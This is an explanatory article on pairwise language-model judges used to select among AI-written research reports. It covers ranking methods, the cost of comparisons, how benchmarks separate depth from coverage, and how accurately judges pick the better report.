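# Pairwise language-model judges as filters for report quality: can they reward depth without losing coverage?

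## How a pairwise judge becomes a filter

A pairwise judge is a language model that receives two texts written for the same task and decides which is better. Developers first used these judges to grade chatbots, and now also use them to choose among research reports written by other language models. A filter is a procedure that uses the judge's verdicts to keep some texts and discard the rest.

The reports are long answers to open questions. Market analyses and policy briefs are common examples. In their survey *Deep Research*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the systems that write these reports into four parts: one splits the question into smaller queries, one searches for sources and filters them, one stores the findings so far, and one writes the answer with citations. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gathered 640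 reports averaging about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The older collections for testing judges held answers that averaged fewer than 500 tokens.

People usually filter reports because the same system can give substantially different results when it runs twice on the same question. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training a research model, traces part of the variation to the search engine, which returned noticeably different results for an identical query within a short interval and even more different ones after a week. A second run may therefore find a source that the first one missed. Since a report can cost as little as a dollar, it makes sense to generate several and keep the best. Increasingly, a model reads them all and chooses.

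### Three judging formats

Chen and colleagues sort judging by what the model receives. In pointwise scoring it receives one report and returns a score. In pairwise comparison it receives two and returns a preference. In listwise ranking it receives the whole set and returns an order, or a score for each report. In every format an instruction comes with the reports. It contains the original question and may add criteria, weights or a reference answer. A bare pairwise instruction could look like this:

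> Below are a research question and two reports that answer it, Report A and Report B. Decide which report would better serve the person who asked the question. Consider how fully each one covers the question, how well it explains and supports its claims, and how clearly it reads. Do not reward length for its own sake. Give your reasons in a few sentences, then finish with one line containing only A, B or TIE.

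Pointwise scoring omits Report B and replaces the last line with a number from 1 to 10. Listwise ranking adds Reports C and D and requires the judge to put the reports in order.

Pointwise scoring is the cheapest to run, at one call per report, but the scores tend to cluster. In *MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a model scored twenty market reports individually on a ten-point scale, and the scores fell between 6.5 and 8.25. Scores this close make it hard for a filter to separate similar candidates from the same system. A listwise judge can rank all the reports in one call, but even four reports of ordinary length add up to 40,000 tokens of input. The pairwise format falls between these, since the model reads only two reports at a time and has to judge the difference between them.

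The method took its present form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The researchers also warned that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

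### One filter, step by step

Suppose a system has written four reports, A to D, on one question. They make six pairs. Judges can favour a report because of its position in the prompt, so a careful operator runs each pair twice, once in each order, which makes twelve calls.

Suppose A beats B and C in both orders but splits with D. B beats C and D in both orders, and C beats D in both orders. The simplest way to rank the four is to count wins across the twelve verdicts, which gives A five, B four, C two and D one. The filter keeps A and discards the other three, which is best-of-N selection with N equal to four.

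Many filters replace the count with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each candidate a hidden quality score q and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(qA) / (exp(qA) + exp(qB)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(qA) shows that the probability depends only on the difference qA − qB. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. For the twelve verdicts above, the scores are roughly 1.39 for A, 0.66 for B, −0.66 for C and −1.39 for D. The fitted chance that A beats B is only 0.67, although A won both of their comparisons, and the chance that A beats D is 0.94, although they won one each. This is because the model fits all the verdicts together, so D's one win over A slightly lowers A's fitted chance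 of beating each of the others.

The order is the same as before, and that is no accident. At the best fit, the number of wins the model expects for each candidate equals the number it actually has. If every pair has had the same number of comparisons, more wins must therefore mean a higher score. In a small, complete round of comparisons the formula adds distances between candidates but picks the same winner. (It also breaks down if one report wins every comparison, because that report's best-fitting score is infinite. The usual repair is a mild penalty on extreme scores.)

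Bradley–Terry helps when some pairs are missing, because it gives three wins against strong opponents more weight than three against weak ones. *Introspective X Training* (2026) used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge and included each training document in just seven comparisons, which were enough to rank the documents stably.

Ties and cycles can complicate the ranking in practice. A win count can award half a point to each side in a tie, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) points to several extensions of Bradley–Terry that allow ties. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that ranks nine research systems, uses an extension that also keeps the strength of each preference on a five-step scale. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits every verdict. With GPT-5.5 as the main judge and both orders averaged, Wu and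 colleagues found strict cycles in only 34 of 11,305 triplets (0.3%), so cycles seem to be a minor problem for a judge of that strength.

### What the comparisons cost

Comparing every pair of N reports takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, which is 6 for four reports, 28 for eight and 190 for twenty. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Each call also contains two reports instead of one. For four reports of 10,000 tokens each, the judge processes about 240,000 tokens of report text over twelve calls, compared with 40,000 for pointwise scoring.

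Judging each criterion separately multiplies the computation again. Wu and colleagues compared nine reports on each of 40 questions, which gave 36 pairs per question. They judged each pair in both orders under each of that question's guidelines, of which there were 323 across all the questions, for a total of 23,256 verdicts. Their whole evaluation, including pointwise scores and source checks, used at least 688 million tokens. Comparing a new system with two existing ones instead of all six cut the estimated token use for adding it by 64% and changed its total score by about 0.3 points out of 100 on average.

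A knockout tournament needs even fewer calls, only N − 1 for N candidates, because each comparison eliminates one report. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both designs, as well as pointwise scoring, as the reward for training a small model to write research reports. They used eight candidate reports per question and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.

| How verdicts became a reward | Judge calls per question | Training time (hours) | Score on Deep Research Bench |
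|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 38.98 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 |

The call counts are exact and useful, but the last column warrants more caution. Each figure comes from a single training run, the score drops by six points between three knockouts and four for no obvious reason, and the model that supplied the training verdicts also graded the results. The table does show fairly clearly that the number of calls is a poor predictor of time. One knockout used fewer calls than pointwise scoring but took five times as long, presumably because the prompts are longer and each round has to wait for the one before. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports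 a similar ratio, with training taking roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one.

A single knockout tournament can also eliminate the best report. With eight reports, the best one has to win three comparisons. If the judge picks the better report 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the best report wins the tournament with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Yang and colleagues repeated the tournament with a fresh draw, which makes the result depend less on any one draw but requires more calls to the judge.

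### What people use the verdicts for

The most direct use, shown in the worked example, is to choose one report per question and deliver it. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes best-of-N selection by a judge as part of many evaluation and deployment pipelines. Such a filter always returns a report, so if all four candidates are poor, the reader gets the least poor one. If all four omit the same topic, the selected report omits it too.

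A filter can instead accept a report only if it beats a baseline, such as the previous draft. *Feedback Descent* (2025) keeps one current best text and compares each new candidate with it. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) does the same with successive revisions of an answer, and when the judge was removed, worse revisions survived. This method takes one comparison per candidate, and the filter can reject every candidate. But each accepted text becomes the next baseline, so if the judge overlooks missing material in one round, later candidates are compared with a text that already lacks it.

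The last use is choosing texts for training, where the verdicts affect far more than the texts the judge compared. *QuRating* (2024) collected GPT-3.5-turbo's verdicts on 250,000 pairs for each of its quality criteria, then trained a much smaller model to predict them, so that it could rate new documents one at a time. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) needs only one pass per comparison, where *QuRating* repeated each one, because it reads the judge's relative probabilities for the answers "A" and "B". Yang and colleagues' reward scheme also uses a judge's verdicts for training. A judge with a slight bias toward one kind of report will sometimes select the wrong report, but when its verdicts are used for training, that bias teaches a model to write that kind of report every time.

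### A working example: MaRGen

MaRGen, which Koshkin and colleagues built and tested on Amazon sales data, is a market-research system made up of agents, language models that each have a set role. In the full design, the system writes several reports from the same prompt, and the user receives only the one that a judge agent ranks first. For each report, one agent runs four to eight database queries and summarises the findings, a second turns them into an illustrated report, and a third reviews it for clarity and layout over up to four rounds. A six-page report takes about seven minutes and costs about a dollar. All the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

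Koshkin and colleagues ranked twenty finished reports by having the model compare them in pairs, repeating each comparison several times to reduce noise. They scored a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, then averaged each report's scores. They describe this average as the proportion of comparisons a report won, but because losses count as −1, it is closer to the proportion won minus the proportion lost. The averages correlated at 0.6 with the mean ratings of two human reviewers. Encouraged by this result, they proposed using the judge as a selector.

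The prompts for the research agent and the judge are both public. The research agent's prompt lists twelve points that the report must cover, from a market overview to financial projections (one of them only if the data exist). The report can be at most 2,500 words, or about 200 words per point, so analysing pricing properly leaves less space for other points. The judge's prompt includes the writers' instructions, followed by a long list of questions. One is "Are all key questions answered?" Another is whether the conclusions are sufficiently non-trivial, which is printed twice, apparently through a pasting error. Others concern sample sizes, readability, limitations and the feasibility of the recommendations. The prompt doesn't assign weights to the questions. After writing a review, the judge must choose report A, report B or a draw.

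Other prompts specify even less. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses one that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but doesn't mention coverage separately. Zheng and colleagues had already listed combining several dimensions of quality into a single metric as a limitation of their own study. The alternative is to write the weights down, so that anyone who disagrees with the balance can see and change it. Wu and colleagues score required coverage, which they call responsiveness, pointwise and give it 30% of the total. They compare reasoning and synthesis pairwise and give the two together 20%.

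A pairwise judge returns a single verdict, with no numbers to show how it weighed depth against coverage. Suppose one report briefly covers all ten matters that a question requires, and another covers only seven but analyzes them in depth. A judge that picks the second has in effect decided that the extra analysis outweighs the three omissions. That may be right for some readers and some omissions, but the people running the filter did not choose that trade-off. If the judge applies it to every pair, how much coverage does the filter lose in exchange for depth?

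## Depth and coverage as separate qualities

To find out how much coverage a filter gives up for depth, its operators have to measure the two separately. Researchers who evaluate report-writing systems have built several measures and mostly agree on what coverage is, but they use "depth" to mean at least four different things.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the required facets that a report treats. A facet is one distinct matter that a complete report on the question should deal with. In practice someone writes a checklist of required points (a rubric, if it also holds weights or quality criteria), and a judge marks each point present or absent. A required point that the report does not contain is an omission. If w is the weight of a point and c is its mark, 1 for present and 0 for absent, then

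coverage = sum(w·c) / sum(w).

Suppose a town wants to know whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the checklist has five points with weights totaling 9: lifetime cost (3), winter range (2), charging sites (2), air quality (1) and resale value (1). A report that omits only winter range has a coverage of 7/9, or 0.78, while one that omits only lifetime cost has 6/9, or 0.67. Without weights both would score 0.80, although a report without the cost is of little use to whoever has to pay for the buses.

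*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored reports on 65 AI research questions with this formula. According to *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for scoring with rubrics, the checklists contain 931 items, or about 14 per question: 14% are core findings with weight 3, 51% are supporting points with weight 2, and 35% are optional details with weight 1. On a typical question, omitting a core finding lowers the score by about 12 points out of 100, and omitting an optional detail lowers it by about 4.

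Other benchmarks weight points differently. In *LifeSearch* (2026), experts choose weights between 0 and 1. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from −5 to 5, where 4 or 5 makes a point mandatory and a negative weight penalises a fault such as an off-topic tangent. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) uses no weights, so every point on a checklist counts the same.

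### Depth

Depth is how far a report explains, analyses and tests the matters it does treat. Wang and colleagues score it on five dimensions. Applied to the winter range of electric buses, they look like this:

- Granularity of reasoning, meaning causal steps instead of general statements. Cold slows the chemistry in the battery, and heating the cabin draws on the same battery, so range falls for two reasons.
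- Multi-layered insight, meaning trade-offs and implications. A bigger battery restores the range but adds weight and cost.
- Critical evaluation. The manufacturer measured the advertised range in mild weather, so it may not hold in January.
- Analytical use of evidence. Another town's winter records help to decide between bigger batteries and charging at midday.
- Insight density, meaning how much of the text does this kind of work and how much is filler.

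If the report contains only the sentence "range falls in cold weather", it mentions winter range with almost no depth.

Wang and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore coverage, factual correctness, presentation, citations and length. The judge scores each report from 0 to 5 on every dimension, and a report wins if it leads by more than one point out of 25. The definition of depth varies somewhat by field. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which grades investment research, also counts explicit assumptions, quantified forecasts and advice that an investor could act on.

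### Length, viewpoints and accuracy

Length is easy to mistake for depth or coverage. According to the scoring instructions in *CogGen* (2026), a paper on a report-writing system, a long report of surface-level facts is not deep, and a concise report can be. Wang and colleagues found that systems that wrote very long reports, such as OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, often failed to synthesize their sources. Some of the length of o3 Deep Research's reports came from printing the same links in both the text and the bibliography.

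Variety of viewpoints also differs from coverage. A report on teenagers and social media could quote a parent, a psychologist, a regulator and a platform on mental health and still cover only one facet. Viewpoints count towards coverage when the question requires them. One of Wang and colleagues' questions on this subject requires six arguments for social media and six against, so a report with only five against is incomplete.

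Accuracy is separate from both depth and coverage. A report can cover every facet and get half of them wrong, and since the depth judge ignores factual errors, a careful analysis of a false figure can score well. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 systems on research tasks and checked whether the pages each report cited supported its statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy, at 94%, but the lowest score for comprehensiveness. Wang and colleagues' coverage scores do partly depend on accuracy, because their judge has to fail a point if the information is incorrect. But the judge is given only the question, the checklist and the report, so it can catch only the errors it recognises.

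### RACE: four scores from one judge

RACE, Du and colleagues' scoring method, rates reports on four dimensions. Comprehensiveness measures whether a report covers the key areas without omitting important parts. Insight, or depth, measures whether it analyses causes, impacts and trends. The other two dimensions are instruction-following and readability.

For each task, the judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) first sets a weight for each dimension, averaged over several attempts, and then writes weighted criteria under each one. It then scores the report and a reference report on the same task side by side on every criterion. The final score is the report's weighted total divided by the sum of the two totals. If the report earns 7.2 and the reference 8.0, the result is 7.2/15.2, or 47.4 on a scale of 100, and a report exactly as good as the reference gets 50. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out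 in *DeepResearch RewardBench* that this squeezes the scores into a narrow range.

Across the 16 systems, Du and colleagues' published scores for comprehensiveness and depth correlate at 0.99. This makes it hard to believe that the two are "orthogonal", as Du and colleagues call all four dimensions, meaning that each measures something the others do not. Better systems may be better at both, or the judge may form one opinion of a report and apply it to every criterion. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the weights hardly matter. When Du and colleagues removed them all, agreement with human experts on pairs of reports fell only from 71.3% to 71.1%.

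This kind of overlap is common, though usually less extreme. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scores five criteria meant to be distinct, but their pairwise correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts. *CogGen* combines completeness and depth into a single five-point score, so a 3 can mean either that a report has important gaps or that it covers everything, but unevenly.

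### DRBench Pro: breadth and depth on a tree

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the judge's overall impression out of its scores. Each of its 144 research questions comes with a hidden tree of linked topics built from Wikipedia. The tree has ten main directions, which branch for up to three steps, and contains about 306 relations on average. In the tree for roguelikes, a genre of video game, one chain links the genre to the 1980 game *Rogue*, then to permanent death, and then to the trick of restoring saved files. The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each relation as covered or not, and two formulas turn the marks into scores.

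For a relation with others below it, let x be its own mark. Its breadth is

B = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average breadth of the relations directly below),

and its depth is

D = 0.25x + 0.75 × d × (0.75 + 0.25x),

where d is an average of the depths directly below, with weights that halve from the deepest branch to the next. At the end of a chain, both scores are simply x. The last bracket in the depth formula equals 1 if the report covers the relation and 0.75 if it doesn't, so a gap in a chain reduces the credit for whatever comes after it. The report's breadth is the plain average over the main directions. Its depth is again the average with halving weights, so one well-developed direction counts for a lot.

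Suppose a small tree has two directions, each with one head relation and two relations below it. A spread-out report covers both heads and one of the lower relations, while a concentrated report covers all of one direction and none of the other. Both cover three of the six relations, so a plain checklist would score them equally.

| | Spread-out report | Concentrated report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coverage | 0.50 | 0.50 |
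| Breadth of each direction | 0.80 and 0.60 | 1 and 0 |
| Depth of each direction | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 and 0 |
| Breadth | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Depth | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The last row is the square root of breadth times depth, which Huang and colleagues call overall coverage. It falls sharply when either score is low. A report that scores 90 on one and 10 on the other would get 30, while a report that scores 50 on both would get 50.

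Across the 16 systems tested, breadth and depth scores correlate at about 0.82, which is high but still low enough for the rankings to differ. The clearest split came on a question about the British entertainment producer Lew Grade. Perplexity Sonar Deep Research scored 27 for breadth and 55 for depth, while Grok 4.5 scored 54 for breadth and 30 for depth. Their overall scores were almost the same, at 39 and 40.

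DRBench Pro's depth is still a kind of coverage, measured along a chain of related knowledge. A report covers the whole roguelike chain by stating that *Rogue* gave the genre its name, that dead characters in it stay dead, and that some players cheat by restoring saved files. It doesn't have to explain why permanent death appealed to players or whether the genre needs it. In practice, covering the chain and explaining it do seem to go together. Three experts rated 72 reports for depth, and among reports on the same question, their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the benchmark's depth score. But a system trained on this score could raise it by adding facts further along the chain without adding any analysis.

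Some researchers use "depth" to describe things other than the report. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) defines depth as the number of a system's search queries that depend on an earlier result, and breadth as the number that don't. Sharma and colleagues describe the question by how many topics it spans and how many reasoning steps it requires. A pairwise judge isn't shown the searches or the plan behind them, so for a filter the useful meaning of depth is the quality of the analysis in the report.

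### Three reports of the same length

Suppose a question has eight equally important facets, and three candidate reports answer it in 2,800 words each.

| Report | Facets treated | Words per facet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 350 | 1.00 |
| B | 5 of 8 | 560 | 0.625 |
| C | 7 of 8 | 400 | 0.875 |

This example uses words per facet as a crude measure of depth. The number of facets times the words per facet is always 2,800, so one can rise only if the other falls. Compared with A, report C covers one fewer facet and gains 50 words (14%) on each of the rest, while report B covers three fewer and gains 210 words (60%). A judge that looked only at depth would rank them B, C, A, the reverse of the order a checklist would produce.

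The conflict between depth and coverage depends on the fixed length. With 4,480 words, a report could treat all eight facets at 560 words each. Tighter prose would also resolve the conflict, because a writer who could fit B's 560 words of analysis per facet into 350 would cover all eight within the original limit. Many reports could be tightened, and a padded one can gain both depth and coverage without getting longer.

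Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by rerunning seven models on 24 questions with a 1,200-word target. Qwen3.8 Max, whose reports had averaged 2,252 words, dropped from 49.1 to 43.3 on the combined score. Gemma 4 31B, which had averaged only 643 words, gained two points by writing more. Qwen3.7 Plus also wrote more but lost two points, so writing more did not always raise the score. At nearly the same length, Qwen3.8 Max still scored five points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so some models fit more into the same number of words.

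The same models also differed in whether they kept more depth or more breadth when writing their reports. Huang and colleagues scored the material each model had retrieved and then the report it wrote. Of the relations fully covered in the material, 47% were no longer fully covered in the report. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 92% of its depth score and 80% of its breadth score, while DeepSeek V4 Flash kept 81% of its depth score and 90% of its breadth score.

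### Systems that are strong on only one quality

Wang and colleagues measured coverage and analytical depth separately on 17 systems from 2025. They used checklists for coverage and, for depth, pairwise comparison with Open Deep Research, an open-source system running on GPT-5. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

| System | Coverage | Depth compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Heavy Deep Research | 89.3 | About level |
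| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 85.0 | Not better |
| Gemini Deep Research | 75.8 | Better |
| Open Deep Research | 65.3 | (baseline) |
| Deerflow+ | 61.6 | Better |

Grok-4 Heavy had the highest coverage of all the systems but was roughly level with the baseline on depth. Its depth result was slightly better than the baseline's, although Wang and colleagues write that only Gemini Deep Research and Deerflow+ beat the baseline. Deerflow+, their improved version of an open-source system, did so while covering less than two thirds of the required points. They attribute its low coverage to limited memory, since searches by several agents can return thousands of pages and some of the evidence is lost when the system compresses them.

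The table shows that a system can be strong on one quality and weak on the other. It doesn't show what a filter would do, because its figures are averages for whole systems, and a filter usually chooses between several reports by one system on one question. Grok-4 Heavy and Deerflow+ differ in their models, their search methods and the way they assemble a report, but two runs of the same system share all of these. If two reports from the same system differ mainly in which sources the search happened to return, the one with better sources may be both deeper and more complete, in which case choosing the deeper report would raise coverage. If they have similar material but divide their words differently, as A and B do, choosing the deeper report would lower coverage.

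### Hard cases

Suppose report B adds one sentence on each of its three missing facets. Its coverage rises from 0.625 to 1.00 under a lenient checklist, but probably stays at 0.625 under Wang and colleagues' rule, which gives a point only if the report delivers everything the item requires. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses a five-level scale for one of its benchmarks. If each new sentence earned 0.25 on such a scale, B's coverage would be 0.72.

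The intermediate figure seems the fairest but is harder to judge consistently. Huang and colleagues compared their judge with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 decisions. Its agreement score (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.89 with two categories and 0.81 when "partially satisfied" was added as a third, so they count partial answers as absent. The wording of each item also matters. A sentence can satisfy "mentions winter range" but not "analyses how winter affects range". A checklist that uses the second, stricter wording measures some depth, so it will partly reward the same things as a depth judge.

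Coverage depends on what the question requires, so leaving out an irrelevant topic does not reduce it. If the user has asked for a summary without a certain topic, Sharma and colleagues count its absence as a success. Under Wang and colleagues' guidelines, annotators reject items that go beyond the question and items that no report could satisfy, such as naming every electric vehicle company in the market.

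Deciding what a question requires is difficult when it doesn't spell everything out. Sharma and colleagues also include points that a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Two careful people could disagree about which points to include, and so about whether a report omits anything. Sometimes the information doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues' rule gives zero for stating that no data was found, the same score as for never raising the matter. That is reasonable for measuring what was delivered, but a reader would much rather be told that no data was found.

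A narrow question, such as why electric buses lose range in the cold, has one topic, and the required points are the steps of the explanation. Leaving out cabin heating makes a report both shallow and incomplete. The technical questions in *ResearcherBench* are partly like this. Xu and colleagues designed their checklists to test conceptual understanding and analysis more than recall, so a high coverage score already implies a fair amount of depth. A filter that rewards depth risks little coverage on such questions. It risks far more on broad ones, where a writer can make room for analysis by dropping a topic.

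## How accurately pairwise judges pick the better report

A filter chooses between reports on the same question, so its judge should be measured by how often it picks the better one. Published agreement figures often pool a judge's scores over many questions and correlate them with human scores instead. A judge can do well on that test and still be of little use to a filter.

### Why pooled agreement misleads

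Suppose a judge gives 90 to each of four reports on an easy question and 60 to each of four reports on a hard one. If human graders also score the first group higher, the judge's scores will correlate strongly with theirs. But a filter can't use the judge's scores to choose among the four reports on either question, because they are all tied.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the size of this problem on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each, all from two Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from the scores of its four answers, leaving only the differences a filter can use. The correlation between these differences, called the within-prompt correlation, was 0.27.

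To show what this means for selection, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement the judge captured:

recovery = (J − R) / (B − R).

Recovery is (J − R)/(B − R), where J is the average quality of the answers the judge picks, R is the average for a random pick, and B is the average for the best answer to each prompt. If B is 0.90, R is 0.74 and J is 0.78, then recovery is 0.04/0.16, or 25%. A judge no better than chance gets 0% and a perfect one gets 100%. GPT-5 got 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

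Ties explain much of this. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave the same score to both answers in 67% of the pairs that shared a prompt. The results also depend on the choice of candidates. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the four serious answers apart.

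The test closest to a typical filter was a pilot with 24 prompts, in which GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers from the same Llama model. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The sample was tiny and the judge was weak. Stronger judges can do far better, at least on mixed candidates. On 500 of the main prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%.

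### Comparing two answers, then four

If ties are the problem, asking the judge to compare answers directly should help. Landesberg tested this by having GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats.

| Format | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores were tied although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it nearly always picked a winner, with an accuracy of 78.5%. So it could tell many of them apart, but the scoring scale did not show this. Its accuracy on all pairs ranged from 66.3% when the answers were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart.

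Landesberg warns that the recovery figures are inflated, because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer, which GPT-5 almost always rejected, and because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. In a smaller test with four candidates, where the judge compared all six pairs, pairwise comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5, while token use roughly doubled.

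Those results come from 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. With 5,000 prompts, the margin of error for recovery was about 2 points either way. If the results vary as much in the small test, the margin would be about 16 points with 100 prompts and 25 with 40, so neither drop is conclusive. The judge also compared each of the six pairs per prompt only once, so it never saw a pair in the reverse order. The advantage of comparison is therefore still unproven for four candidates, although it is well supported for two.

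### Research reports of similar length

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, DeepResearch RewardBench, to test judges on research reports. They collected reports from 19 families of systems on questions from two existing benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and ResearcherBench, and scored them by each benchmark's own method, RACE for the first and a weighted checklist, marked by o3-mini, for the second. They then formed sets of two, three or four reports on the same question and applied three conditions:

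- The scores had to be consistent. At least three of RACE's four dimensions had to follow the overall order, and for checklist scores a second model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to support o3-mini's order.
- The reports' lengths had to be within 10% of each other after the removal of links.
- The best and worst scores could differ by at most 10 points for RACE or 30 for the checklist, which excluded easy choices.

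Three annotators with doctoral training then ranked each set independently. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded sets on which no consensus emerged. This left 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets. (The length matching was not perfect. One published example pairs a report of 6 kilobytes with one of 27.)

The table gives the accuracy of six of the judges, all models from 2025, in percent.

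| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Best of four | Full order of three | Full order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 47.1 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 87.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 61.6 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 70.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 66.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.9 | 70.3 | 48.5 |
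| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0 | 62.3 | 54.5 | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 |

The two highest scores on pairs need some caution, because GPT-4.1 helped score some of the ResearcherBench reports at an early stage and Kimi K2 Instruct is from the same family as the model that checked o3-mini's order. The other four judges scored between 80% and 82%, which is probably a safer estimate for a good judge of that generation.

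Ranking the whole set got harder as reports were added, and every judge in the table did worse with four reports than with three. Picking only the best report did not always get harder. GPT-4.1 dropped from 91.9% on pairs to 57.6% on quadruplets, but Qwen3-235B Thinking rose from 80.6% to 87.9%. With only 33 quadruplets, one verdict changes a judge's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The judges read all three or four reports at once, so these figures don't show how well a filter that ranked reports from pairwise verdicts would do.

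Liu and colleagues also had the judges score each report separately, which lowered accuracy on pairs by an average of 24.8 points. Qwen3-235B Instruct's accuracy was only 52.5%. Its scores, like the other judges', tended to cluster, most often at 80 and 85. A tie counts as an error here, so separate scoring looks somewhat worse than it would in a filter that broke ties at random. But 25 points is a large gap, and it grew to 28.4 points with four reports.

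### What the wrong verdicts had in common

The researchers examined 52 wrong verdicts by Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 33 of them (63.5%), the judge decided by criteria that were not in the rubric. In one case, all three judges preferred a report with newer sources to one that covered more of the checklist.

Three other types of error accounted for four verdicts each: gaps in the judge's knowledge, overlooked citation problems, and a preference for length or visible structure. In one of the knowledge errors, two judges dismissed a Chinese film's real box-office figure as fabricated because they read *yi*, a unit of 100 million, as a billion. Both reports contained the figure, but the judges objected to it in only one. The remaining seven verdicts came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no reasoning to classify.

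The 52 verdicts came from 20 hand-picked hard cases, so the percentages could be unrepresentative. However, an automatic classification of every wrong verdict put almost the same share, 61.5%, down to criteria outside the rubric. Liu and colleagues expect a panel of different judges to reduce errors specific to one model, such as gaps in knowledge, but not errors from applying outside criteria, which all three judges made at about the same rate.

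These verdicts may not be mistakes. The judges did not see the rubrics, but the "correct" answers rest partly on scores that other models gave using them. Annotators checked the answers, but they had the same rubrics. A judge that prefers newer sources could be right about what a reader needs. For the ResearcherBench questions, however, the rubric score is weighted coverage, so a judge that disagrees with it will often choose the less complete report. An operator who needs a particular kind of completeness therefore can't assume that asking only for the better report will select for it.

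### Longer documents and expert labels

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench, a benchmark with labels from human experts. Its 1,966 texts average about 9,250 tokens and range from research reports and scientific surveys to creative writing. They tested eight judge configurations, including GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-Max, with four kinds of instruction: a bare request, a request with a rubric, one with a reference text, and one with both. Mean accuracy over these 32 settings was 0.564. The best setting, Qwen3-Max with a reference text, reached 0.674.

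This is much lower than the 80% on DeepResearch RewardBench, but the judges in LongJudgeBench scored the research reports one at a time, and Chen and colleagues derived preferences by comparing the scores. The low figures for reports are therefore weak evidence about pairwise judges. The researchers compare the overall mean with a random baseline of 0.5, which is too high wherever there were ties. When the experts called a tie, the judge was correct only if it called one too, so a judge that guessed winners at random would score below 0.5.

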